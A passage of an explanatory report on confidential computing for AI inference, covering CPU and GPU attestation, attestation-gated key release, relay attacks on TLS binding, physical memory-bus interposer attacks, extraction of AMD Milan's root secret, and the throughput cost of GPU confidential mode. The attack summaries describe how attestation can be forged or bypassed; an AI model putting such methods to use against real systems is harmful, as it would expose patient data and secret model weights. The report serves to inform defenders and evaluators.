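The GPU's report contains nothing about the program that receives the prompts, and the CPU's report doesn't automatically cover the GPU. Intel therefore considers GPU-only attestation incomplete. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running groups of confidential VMs. The system uses the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

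Valid CPU and GPU reports could still come from different machines. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the VM obtains the GPU's report and embeds it, along with machine details, in the user-data field of its TDX quote. Since that field has only 64 bytes, it presumably holds a hash of the combined data. The CPU's signature then covers both reports, so swapping in a report from another GPU would invalidate the quote.

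The hospital can also have Intel's attestation service do the checking. The service verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and returns both results in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs. For each one, Intel's sample result shows whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates were valid, whether the driver and VBIOS manifests passed their checks, and whether debugging was disabled. A single true-or-false value summarises the results for all the GPUs.

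This is convenient, but the hospital has to trust the service and rely on it being available. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, though it still needs reference manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. In a design from Cohere, a developer of language models, a program on the customer's computer checks the CPU's evidence, which leaves NVIDIA as the only outside verifier. NVIDIA says its service runs in an attested enclave.

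The full check takes seconds at most. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of a TDX confidential VM with an H200 GPU. That is close to a best case because the verifier ran on the same host and Intel's certificates were already cached locally. The researchers also skipped part of the quote verification because their Intel system was a pre-production model, and they ignored GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise.

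### Releasing a key only after the check

Attestation can also control access to secrets, such as the weights of a proprietary model that a developer installs in the hospital's own data centre. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the hospital the encrypted files.
2. It gives the decryption key to a key broker, a server that releases keys only under set conditions. Here the condition is a list of acceptable measurements.
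3. The confidential VM starts, loads the encrypted files and sends its attestation to the broker.
4. The broker checks the attestation and, if it passes, sends the key to the VM.
5. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

If the hospital's administrator starts a different program, or the same program with different settings, that program gets the encrypted files but no key. The same method protects stored data. The hospital could keep its archive encrypted on a cloud provider's disks and release the key only to a program it has approved.

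Whoever controls the broker can hand out the keys, so NVIDIA tells customers to run it in a trusted environment. Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential VM. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* applies the same method to the VM's own disk. If attestation fails, the disk stays encrypted and the VM can't finish starting. Once the VM is running, the paper's system repeats attestation about every 72 minutes with a new nonce.

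The broker must also know which program it is giving the key to. Many operators use Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs in packages called containers. A launch measurement covers the VM but not the containers that Kubernetes starts in it later. Confidential AI points out that two different programs on the same VM would have the same attestation, so either could obtain the other's keys. It solves this by adding an identity for each program to the attested data.

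Schambach and colleagues describe a related weakness. A Kubernetes administrator with full rights can open a root command line inside a confidential VM. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the administrator is now inside the VM it protects. In their system, a measured kernel module hashes the AI program, and only that program receives the keys. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. The extra check took about 15 milliseconds on average.

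### Tying the connection to the machine

An ordinary TLS certificate shows that the hospital has reached the server with a certain name. Neither the certificate nor a valid attestation shows by itself that the connection ends inside a confidential VM.

Suppose the machine owner mounts a relay attack by putting an ordinary server in front of a genuine confidential VM. The hospital connects to that server and sends a nonce. The server forwards the nonce to the VM, receives a genuine new report and passes it back. The signature, measurements and nonce are correct, so the hospital sends the patient record, and the ordinary server reads it.

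The usual defence is for the VM to generate a TLS key pair in its protected memory and put a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field when it requests the report. The hospital hashes the public key of its current connection and checks that the two hashes match. If the machine owner's server uses its own key, the hashes differ, and if it presents the VM's public key, it can't complete the connection because it lacks the matching private key. A 256-bit hash fills half of the field and leaves room for a nonce of the same length.

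Researchers disagree about how well this works. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers a nonce alone weak but regards including the server's certificate as robust, since an attacker would then need a private key leaked from the protected environment. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) modelled seven ways of binding a report to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on keys. These included the nonce, the server's public key and several combinations. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol models for attacks, they found that all seven allowed relay attacks.

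Systems from Meta, Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI used methods on that list. Meta's is Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses, according to SC Media UK. According to the public record of the Cocos AI flaw, CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker who extracts the temporary TLS private key can impersonate the VM, because the report is tied to the key but not to the connection. So this attack does need a leaked key, as *TEE Anchor* assumes. The two sides disagree about whether a secure design may depend on that key never leaking.

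Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the two ends of the connection share secret keys and the report can include a value derived from them. A relaying server has separate connections to the hospital and the VM, each with different secrets, so a report made for one connection doesn't match the other connection's secrets. Standards for this are unsettled. One proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, but IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), a draft at the internet's main standards body, still combines attestation with the handshake. This is meant to prove that the handshake's signing key is inside the attested environment.

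### A complete exchange: Minions Secure

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford University, describes Minions Secure, a prototype for private chat with a model in the cloud. The prototype used an H100 and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the hospital used it to summarise a record, the exchange would go as follows.

The hospital's computer and the confidential VM first agree on a shared secret. They use new keys for each session, so someone who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt old conversations.

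Before sending any patient data, the hospital's computer requests attestations from the CPU and GPU. It checks that the CPU is a genuine AMD chip running SEV-SNP, that the GPU is a genuine H100, and that both are in confidential mode. It also compares the VM's launch measurement with a value that the Stanford group published. These checks take 2 to 6 seconds, including requests to Azure's and NVIDIA's attestation services, and happen once at the start of each chat.

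The computer then encrypts and signs the record, numbers it to prevent replay, and sends it. The record and the summary pass through the VM and the GPU as described earlier.

With Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the protection added just under 1% to the latency. That figure almost certainly leaves out the initial attestation, because a 2-second check would add as little as 1% only if the response took more than three minutes. If the hospital asked a single short question, the check would cause most of the added delay it noticed, but the delay would hardly matter in a long chat. Encrypting and decrypting the messages added only milliseconds.

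Biderman and colleagues built the prototype to measure speed, and nobody has audited its security. The VM on Azure contains closed-source code, so users have to trust Microsoft, which the design should make unnecessary. The group also computed its reference measurement once, on the running VM, so a match shows that the software is the same as it was then, but not what it does. Their description doesn't make clear how the report is tied to the key exchange, a link that should prevent a relay attack.

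### What a valid report doesn't prove

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe its behaviour. An inference program that logs every prompt and sends the log to its developer can still produce a valid attestation, and so can one with a serious bug. Mihalcea (2026) warns in *Properties and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* that a valid attestation means only that the evidence is authentic and correctly signed. The user still has to decide which software is acceptable.

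A launch measurement also describes only the machine's state at startup. If an attacker exploits a bug an hour later, a new report with a new nonce will still contain the same measurement. Mihalcea wants users to be able to request new evidence during a long connection, but this helps only if the evidence includes measurements of the running system. *Proof of Cloud* points out that a standard report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

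Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting the data owner audit how the program handles private data. Without an audit, the data owner has to trust the model owner. The developer can make an audit possible by publishing the program's source code. The weights can stay secret because the program can load them from a separate encrypted file.

The hospital must then check that the measurement matches the source code. An auditor reads the code, compiles it and calculates the expected measurement. Asad and colleagues mention a tool that calculates it for AMD systems from the VM's firmware, kernel, initial file system, start-up options and number of virtual processors. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. A date stored in the program or a slightly newer version of a library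 is enough to change the measurement. Hospitals that lack the staff for this can use a measurement that independent auditors have confirmed.

Software changes often, so someone has to maintain the list of accepted measurements. If the operator does this privately, it could add a version that records prompts and use it on only one customer. This is harder to hide if the operator must enter each measurement in a public log that nobody can secretly edit, and the hospital's verifier rejects any measurement that isn't there. The operator can still publish a harmful version, but the log leaves evidence for auditors to find. Cohere's verification program accepts new policies only with a valid signature from Sigstore, a public system for signing software that also keeps such a log.

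Real services may not let a user verify every machine that handles a prompt. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar tested one service in August 2026. The user's computer encrypted each prompt for an attested gateway. The gateway decrypted the prompt and forwarded it to an attested router, which sent it to a GPU machine. Bednar could verify the gateway and the router, but not the GPU machine. The gateway was also running a development version of its base software.

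Even when the code is public, the hospital still has to trust the chip manufacturers. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it from source. If the firmware's measurements match NVIDIA's manifests, the hospital learns that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved. NVIDIA also certifies the GPU's identity and decides which certificates to revoke. AMD and Intel play a similar role for their CPUs, and anyone who obtains their signing secrets can forge reports. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted such a secret from AMD's Milan chips using software alone.

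## What can the machine owner still see or break?

The machine owner can still shut down the hospital's job, watch how much data goes in and out, and exploit flaws in the CPU. An owner who opens the server can mount further attacks. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal a key that Intel's CPUs use to certify attestations. Stealing this key also undermines the GPU's protection.

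### What the manufacturers exclude

Confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability, because the owner can always stop the VM or detach the GPU. The hospital would then get no summary, but its record would stay secret.

The limits on physical protection are less obvious. *Proof of Cloud* and Gu and colleagues together give this picture:

| What the machine owner does | Does the design aim to protect against it? |
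|---|---|
| Reads the VM's memory from the hypervisor | Yes |
| Taps or alters the traffic between CPU and GPU | Yes |
| Takes out the CPU's memory modules and reads them elsewhere | Yes |
| Puts a device between the CPU and its memory while the server runs | No |
| Opens the GPU package and probes the memory inside | No |
| Switches the machine off | No |

Putting a device on the CPU's memory connection turned out to be much easier than opening a GPU package.

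### Sizes, timing and command metadata

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate length or when it was sent. The host carries all traffic between the VM, the network and the GPU, so it can record both. An answer usually leaves the GPU one token at a time, so the host can probably estimate the length of the hospital's summary by counting transfers. This is harder if the GPU serves 64 users in one step, because their tokens may leave together. But each user's answer still goes out over a separate network connection, which the host can also observe.

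Researchers had previously reconstructed neural networks by watching unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make this harder. They also looked for information that remains readable on an H100, and sorted the traffic between CPU and GPU into six types:

| Traffic | What the host can see or change | Judgement of Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Message headers and queue positions | Leaks which commands are running; changes could partly undermine integrity |
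| Memory transfers through the GSP | How long each transfer takes | Possible leak of transfer sizes |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves with each fault | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Set-up of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Command queues and completion signals of the Secure Processor (SEC2) | Leaks these fields; signatures should stop altered commands |
| Erasure of freed memory | Erase commands and completion signals | The host can watch erasures and fake the completion signals |
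| User data and kernel launches | Unknown | None, because the software is closed |

The first type is the most serious of the confirmed leaks. The driver encrypts the content of each management command but leaves its header in plaintext. One header field gives the number of parts in the message, which often identifies the command when there are several parts. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. The GPU might then run commands in the wrong order, repeat them or skip them. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

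The timing leak is weaker because it lets a host tell a large transfer from a small one but learn little else. Over the lifetime of one VM, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP. Those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. NVIDIA could remove the difference by making all transfers take equally long, or hide it with random delays.

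None of the confirmed leaks exposes a prompt, an answer or a model weight. The last row of the table matters most for inference, but for that row Gu and colleagues could only reason about what NVIDIA's software ought to encrypt. They tested one H100 at a time with two driver versions, so the results may not apply to newer drivers or to Blackwell. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Cheap devices on the memory connection

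The three physical attacks of 2025 all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the weakness in CPU memory encryption described earlier, which is that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel dropped such protections from the server version so that the encrypted memory could grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

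| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Brief or limited access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the host's operating system |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Systems affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
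| What it obtains | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | The key that certifies Intel attestations; signing keys inside an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes encrypted data without altering it and matches ciphertexts to known values until it can work out a secret. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the device used in the attack from second-hand electronics.

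Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The processor's own checks are meant to stop this aliasing, but they can't detect what happens beyond the processor's pins. Intel and AMD had already responded to a similar attack from 2024, but Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM evades a check made at start-up because it creates the aliases later. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

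TEE.fail extends WireTap to current servers. Chuang and colleagues tapped server memory with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyser. Earlier work had put the cost of such tapping at about $170,000, and some operators of confidential services had dismissed these attacks as laboratory exercises. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

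Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it on the wires to the memory modules.

### A GPU report from another computer

A user checks two attestation reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. TEE.fail lets the machine owner forge the CPU report and present a genuine report from a GPU that isn't running the user's workload, so the owner can pass both checks without breaking into the GPU.

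The forged report is the CPU's. Each Intel server has a key that certifies the keys used to sign its quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Anyone who has the key can sign a TDX quote with any content on any computer, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that the computer could even have another manufacturer's CPU.

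NVIDIA's attestation report proves that some genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but it isn't tied to a particular VM. The researchers took a report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX. The two applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

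If the hospital used such a service, it would see valid CPU and GPU reports, but the machine owner would read the patient record in ordinary memory.

The safeguards from the previous section don't help once the CPU key has leaked. A VM can embed the GPU's report and the hash of its own TLS key in its TDX quote, but a machine owner with the stolen key can forge a quote containing any values for these. A nonce doesn't help, since the owner can pass it to the real GPU and get a fresh report. A key broker that trusts the forged quote would give the owner the key that decrypts a developer's secret weights.

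NVIDIA does not appear to have announced a fix. Intel has offered a combined check of the VM and its GPUs since at least June 2026, but it still relies on the CPU's signature. Tying each GPU report to one VM would stop an attacker from borrowing someone else's GPU. It would probably not stop an owner with a real GPU and a stolen CPU key, because they could pose as the VM and hold the GPU's session keys.

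### A root secret from AMD's Milan processors

AMD's stated threat model excludes physical attacks, but it covers the attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to replace the motherboard's firmware, which an administrator can do through the server's remote management controller without opening the machine.

The target is the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD designed the derivation so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. In simplified form, firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and the chip computes the secret for version *v* by hashing the root secret repeatedly:

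secret for version *v* = root secret hashed (255 − *v*) times

Firmware version 20 gets the root secret hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets it hashed 234 times. Version 21 can therefore compute version 20's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 20 can't compute version 21's because reversing a hash is infeasible. An attacker who breaks into version 20 can forge reports only for version 20 and older, and users can reject those.

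All of this depends on the root secret staying hidden. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor of an EPYC 7413, a Milan chip, by exploiting a flaw in old firmware. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the stored root secret but had not properly blocked writing to that part of the chip. They used this to recover the secret in two ways, which let them forge a valid report for any firmware version, including the newest.

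AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need for action on the second stage, because it depends on the first.

This reply doesn't solve the problem for a remote user. The machine owner chooses which firmware to install, and the chip's permanent start-up code doesn't block older versions. The owner can install the flawed firmware, extract the secret and then claim to be running the latest release. The hospital can't detect this from the version number, so its safest policy is to reject all Milan chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker could presumably combine a forged Milan report with a borrowed GPU report, as in TEE.fail, though Shen and Qin didn't test that.

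Other software attacks on confidential VMs keep appearing. Shen and Qin list attacks in which the hypervisor runs a VM one instruction at a time, sends it malicious interrupts, or reads performance counters and power measurements to infer secrets. One attack adds code to the VM's kernel through hardware description tables that the launch measurement doesn't cover. AMD (2026) disclosed more flaws in May, including one that could let a host administrator run code on the security processor. AMD has released fixes for many of these problems, so the hospital's verifier should require recent firmware. Gu and colleagues point out that breaking into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection, because the VM holds the data before the GPU gets it and can fully configure the GPU.

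AMD and Intel both sign attestations with ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so whether the weaknesses affect attestation is unknown.

### How Intel and AMD responded

AMD and Intel consider interposers, which are devices placed on the memory connection, out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay. The TDX checks described earlier therefore protect against a malicious hypervisor but not necessarily against an interposer.

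Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The mode gives some extra protection against Battering RAM but is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which only needs to read the traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it can't change the encryption in existing CPUs with an update. According to *TEE Anchor*, a robust hardware fix is also unlikely soon, partly because Intel dropped the older and stronger design for performance reasons.

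The line between in-scope and out-of-scope attacks isn't absolute. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that also needs physical access, and AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. A firmware update could fix that flaw, but the memory encryption is built into the chip.

Intel and AMD had excluded these attacks from their documented protections years before anyone carried them out, so they haven't broken a promise. But they assume that a trustworthy party looks after the server. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that attestation doesn't tell the user who that party is. Intel advises users to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and suggests that owners use machines' certificates to identify the ones they control.

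### Can a machine prove where it is?

*Proof of Cloud* turns this advice into a protocol. It adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records and signs hashes of the software a machine starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and Intel certifies the CPU. The verifier compares the measurements in the TPM's report with those in the CPU's. If they match and both certificates are valid, it concludes that the VM is running on one of that provider's machines. Someone who has only a stolen Intel key can't produce the TPM's report.

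The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP measures the VM only at launch, so it doesn't yet support the method, which also needs later measurements. The ordinary version relies on a virtual TPM, which a compromised hypervisor could undermine. A stricter version, for customers who rent a whole physical server, measures the hypervisor too.

Chuang and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, in which users accept only specific CPUs they know are in secure places, so a key stolen from any other CPU would be useless. Some blockchain services, where strangers can contribute servers, are adopting one or both methods.

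Both methods assume that the place itself is safe. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud provider wouldn't tamper with its own servers, because discovery would cost it more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a large provider, but it means trusting the company that confidential inference was supposed to keep out. Whether the method helps depends on who the adversary is:

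| Adversary | Can it attach an interposer? | Does proof of location help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that claims to use a large cloud but secretly runs its own server | Yes | Yes, because its server lacks the provider's certificate |
| A cloud administrator who works remotely | No | No, because this administrator would use software attacks |
| A technician in the data centre | Yes | No, because the machine's certificate is valid |
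| The cloud provider, or a government that can compel it | Yes | No, because the provider issues the certificate |
| A hospital that hosts a developer's secret weights | Yes | No, because the machine is in the hospital's own building |

The first case is common when a user buys from a small AI company and can't see whose servers it rents. But Rezabek (2026) notes that in an ordinary cloud contract, the VM operator, host manager and hardware owner are usually one company, or several bound by contracts. A hospital that rents a GPU directly already knows which provider has its data. It has to rely on that provider's contract, staff checks and locked server rooms to keep interposers out.

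The developer in the last row is in a weaker position, because its adversary has the server and can take as long as it likes to attack it. Attestation and encrypted memory still stop the hospital's administrators from copying the weights with ordinary software. To protect the weights from someone willing to open the server, the developer would have to keep the machine in a data centre the hospital doesn't control.

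## Where does the lost time go?

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a single GPU, most of the lost time goes to sending commands from the CPU to start the GPU's work and copying each new token back. Software can greatly reduce both delays. In tests on one B200, the throughput overhead ranged from 39% to almost nothing, mostly because of differences in software. Models spread over several GPUs also lose time to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

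The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, whose company, Confidential AI, sells confidential computing. They ran each test twice on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs, once in a confidential VM with the GPU in confidential mode and once in an ordinary VM with the mode off. Their figures therefore combine the slowdowns from CPU and GPU protection. They also restarted the machine between runs, because earlier jobs could leave the GPU in a state that distorted the results. One early run without these precautions showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

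Two other companies that sell confidential computing, Tinfoil and Phala, have published tests on the B300. Tinfoil's are in a post, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), and Phala's are in a paper, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). All three companies benefit from low overhead figures, though each also published losses of more than 25%.

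### Arithmetic at nearly full speed

Yin and Wang tested matrix multiplication, a model's main operation, on a B300 GPU. The GPU performed 1,573.7 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,569.8 trillion in confidential mode, a difference of 0.2%. They also recorded 96,000 multiplications as a single job, so that the CPU did no work between them. The job took 7.03 seconds in normal mode and 7.04 in confidential mode.

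One of their tests did show a larger drop, with a program that accessed one gibibyte of GPU memory running about 9% slower in confidential mode. The program may have measured the delay in starting the work rather than the speed of the memory, since a fixed delay of about 33 microseconds per gibibyte would produce the same 9%. Memory that was 9% slower would also take longer to supply the weights at each decode step, but decode lost only 1 to 3% in tests that removed the other sources of overhead.

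### The price of a submission

Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU, usually to launch a kernel, is called a submission. To time submissions, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that contained no inference software. On a B200, one submission took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. When the CPU only checked whether the GPU had finished, confidential mode made almost no difference. Verma and Drean found a similar pattern on a B300:

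| Operation | GPU | Normal mode (µs) | Confidential mode (µs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submission (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 3.45 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| Check that the GPU has finished (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| One kernel launch in a continuous series (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |
| One kernel launch, then wait for the result (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |

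Encrypting the submissions takes little of the extra time. In a decode test by Asad and Grunseid, the encryption library used 0.5% of the CPU's time. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from setup before the encryption. They couldn't say what the setup consists of or why it takes longer on Blackwell than on Hopper. On Hopper, launches in a continuous series slowed by a factor of about 2.0.

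Asad and Grunseid turn their measurement into a simple model:

added time per step = submissions per step × about 12 microseconds

They apply it to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, running on one B200 in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. With eight requests at once, throughput fell 33% in confidential mode, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces one token per request, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds (8/1,772 of a second) in normal mode and 6.79 milliseconds (8/1,179 of a second) in confidential mode. Dividing the added 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds per submission gives about 185 to 190 submissions per step, and they say that vLLM makes about 185.

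The match is less convincing than it looks, because the paper doesn't describe a separate count of the submissions and elsewhere attributes the same vLLM result to the delay in copying tokens back to the CPU. Some of the 2.28 milliseconds may well come from that delay.

If the added time per step is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the step time as each step does more work. Asad and Grunseid expect this overhead to fall from 50% of the normal step time with a batch of eight requests to about 15% at the batch sizes common in production. The share is also smaller for larger models, because their steps take longer.

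### Starting a whole step with one submission

A CUDA graph reduces the number of submissions. The program records a fixed sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single submission. Without a graph, in eager mode, the CPU submits each kernel separately.

Asad and Grunseid compared the two methods with a program that imitates one decode step at a batch size of eight. It runs 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, followed by an output layer, and then copies a token back to the CPU. In eager mode this takes about 181 launches.

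| Method | Normal mode (µs per step) | Confidential mode (µs per step) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04 times |

The graph cut the added time from 3,714 microseconds to 89, so the separate launches caused nearly all of it. But the 12-microsecond model predicts only about 2,200 microseconds for 181 launches. Each launch actually added about 20 microseconds, close to the 19 that Verma and Drean measured on the B300. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, because a launch took about 31 microseconds when they set up the server for eight confidential GPUs.

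The model can also overestimate the lost time. The CPU can send commands while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, so a slower submission causes a delay only if the GPU runs out of work. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) demonstrates this without confidential mode, using Qwen-2.5-7B with a single request. A launch took the CPU about 30 microseconds on both test machines, but each kernel ran for about 10 microseconds on an H100 and about 200 on the much slower L4. CUDA graphs cut the H100's step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, and the L4's only from 64.48 to 62.50. Slow submissions should therefore cause the most delay when a fast GPU runs many short kernels.

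Inference programs can't always record a complete step as one graph. By default, vLLM splits the graph at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, so a step still needs many submissions. Turning graphs off entirely, known as eager mode, is much worse. Qwen3.5-9B then produced 246 tokens per second in normal mode and 127 in confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead.

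### How a small copy holds up the next step

After each decode step, the new tokens are copied from the GPU to the CPU, which sends them to users and checks which answers have finished. In normal mode, the program starts this copy and prepares the next step without waiting for it to finish. vLLM's *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX* describes this overlap, in which the CPU sets up the data for the next batch while the GPU runs the current one. The overlap matters especially on Blackwell because, according to vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell*, these GPUs are so fast that the CPU often can't supply work quickly enough.

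In confidential mode, the token returns through a staging buffer, and the CPU has to decrypt it. Verma and Drean explain that the copy command, which normally returns at once, can block the program until the copy is complete. The GPU finishes its step and sits idle because the scheduler, the part of the program that prepares the next step, is still waiting for the copy. This idle time accounts for most of the lost time. The copy itself took only 5.3 microseconds in another of the simulated decode tests by Asad and Grunseid.

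The tests of this effect ran on a B200 with SGLang, another open-source inference program. Qwen3-8B ran with overlap switched on, while Nemotron-3-Super-120B ran without it in both modes. Part of the Nemotron model uses a design called Mamba, which updates a running state with every token. SGLang switches overlap off for it because each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

| Model | Overlap | Requests at once | Normal mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Loss |
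|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-120B | Off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron-120B | Off | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-120B | Off | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |

With 64 requests, Qwen3-8B kept the GPU busy 74% of the time in normal mode but only 57% in confidential mode. The wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

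Confidential mode added between 0.33 and 0.36 milliseconds to Nemotron's time per token at all three loads. It added 2.8 milliseconds to Qwen3-8B's at 64 requests, about eight times as much. Nemotron is a much larger model with longer steps, so the same delay would be a smaller share of each step, but model size alone can't explain why the delay itself was so much longer on Qwen3-8B.

Slow submissions may account for some of those 2.8 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid describe the Qwen3-8B run as eager in one place and as using CUDA graphs for decode in another. Nemotron also lost more time in prefill than its throughput suggests. Confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token by 2 to 10%, depending on the load and the graph settings.

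### Are launches or copies to blame?

Yin and Wang attribute nearly all the lost time in vLLM to calls that allocate memory and copy a small piece of data to the GPU, rather than to launches. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 requests at once, and steady-state throughput fell from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, or 26%. vLLM made six allocate-and-copy calls per step, and a profiler showed that their average duration rose from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. The 1,138 calls in the recording accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

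Launch overhead alone looks too small to explain this result. Confidential mode added 8.7 milliseconds per token, which would take more than 700 submissions at 12 microseconds each. Yin and Wang also report that eager mode slowed inference equally with and without confidential mode, though this conflicts with the other two groups' findings. Recording the full step as one graph performed slightly worse than vLLM's default.

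The copies don't seem to be the root cause either. Yin and Wang modified vLLM to combine some of the copies, reuse memory and avoid extra command queues, but no version saved more than 1 millisecond per token. When they timed 32-byte copies from the GPU in isolation, each took about 40 microseconds in confidential mode, far less than the 1,389 microseconds shown by the profiler. Much of the time that the profiler assigned to the copies was therefore probably spent waiting for other work.

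Changing the schedule made a much bigger difference. vLLM's default setting, async scheduling, overlaps the copying of one step's tokens with the preparation of the next. Yin and Wang switched it off in both modes:

| vLLM scheduling | Normal mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Async (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Synchronous | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

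Without overlap, normal mode got slower and confidential mode got faster. Yin and Wang attribute the gain to the fact that, in confidential mode, copies within one program's GPU session have to take turns, so trying to overlap them brings no benefit but still takes time to coordinate. The remaining difference between the modes was 0.36 milliseconds per token, about the same as for Nemotron, although the GPU, model and inference program were all different.

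Lost overlap therefore better explains the lost time for large batches on vLLM, because a step with 128 requests gives the GPU enough work to hide most slow submissions. At eight requests, Qwen3.5-9B's steps are so short that slow submissions could plausibly cause more of the loss. In the simulated decode step, they more than doubled the step time in eager mode.

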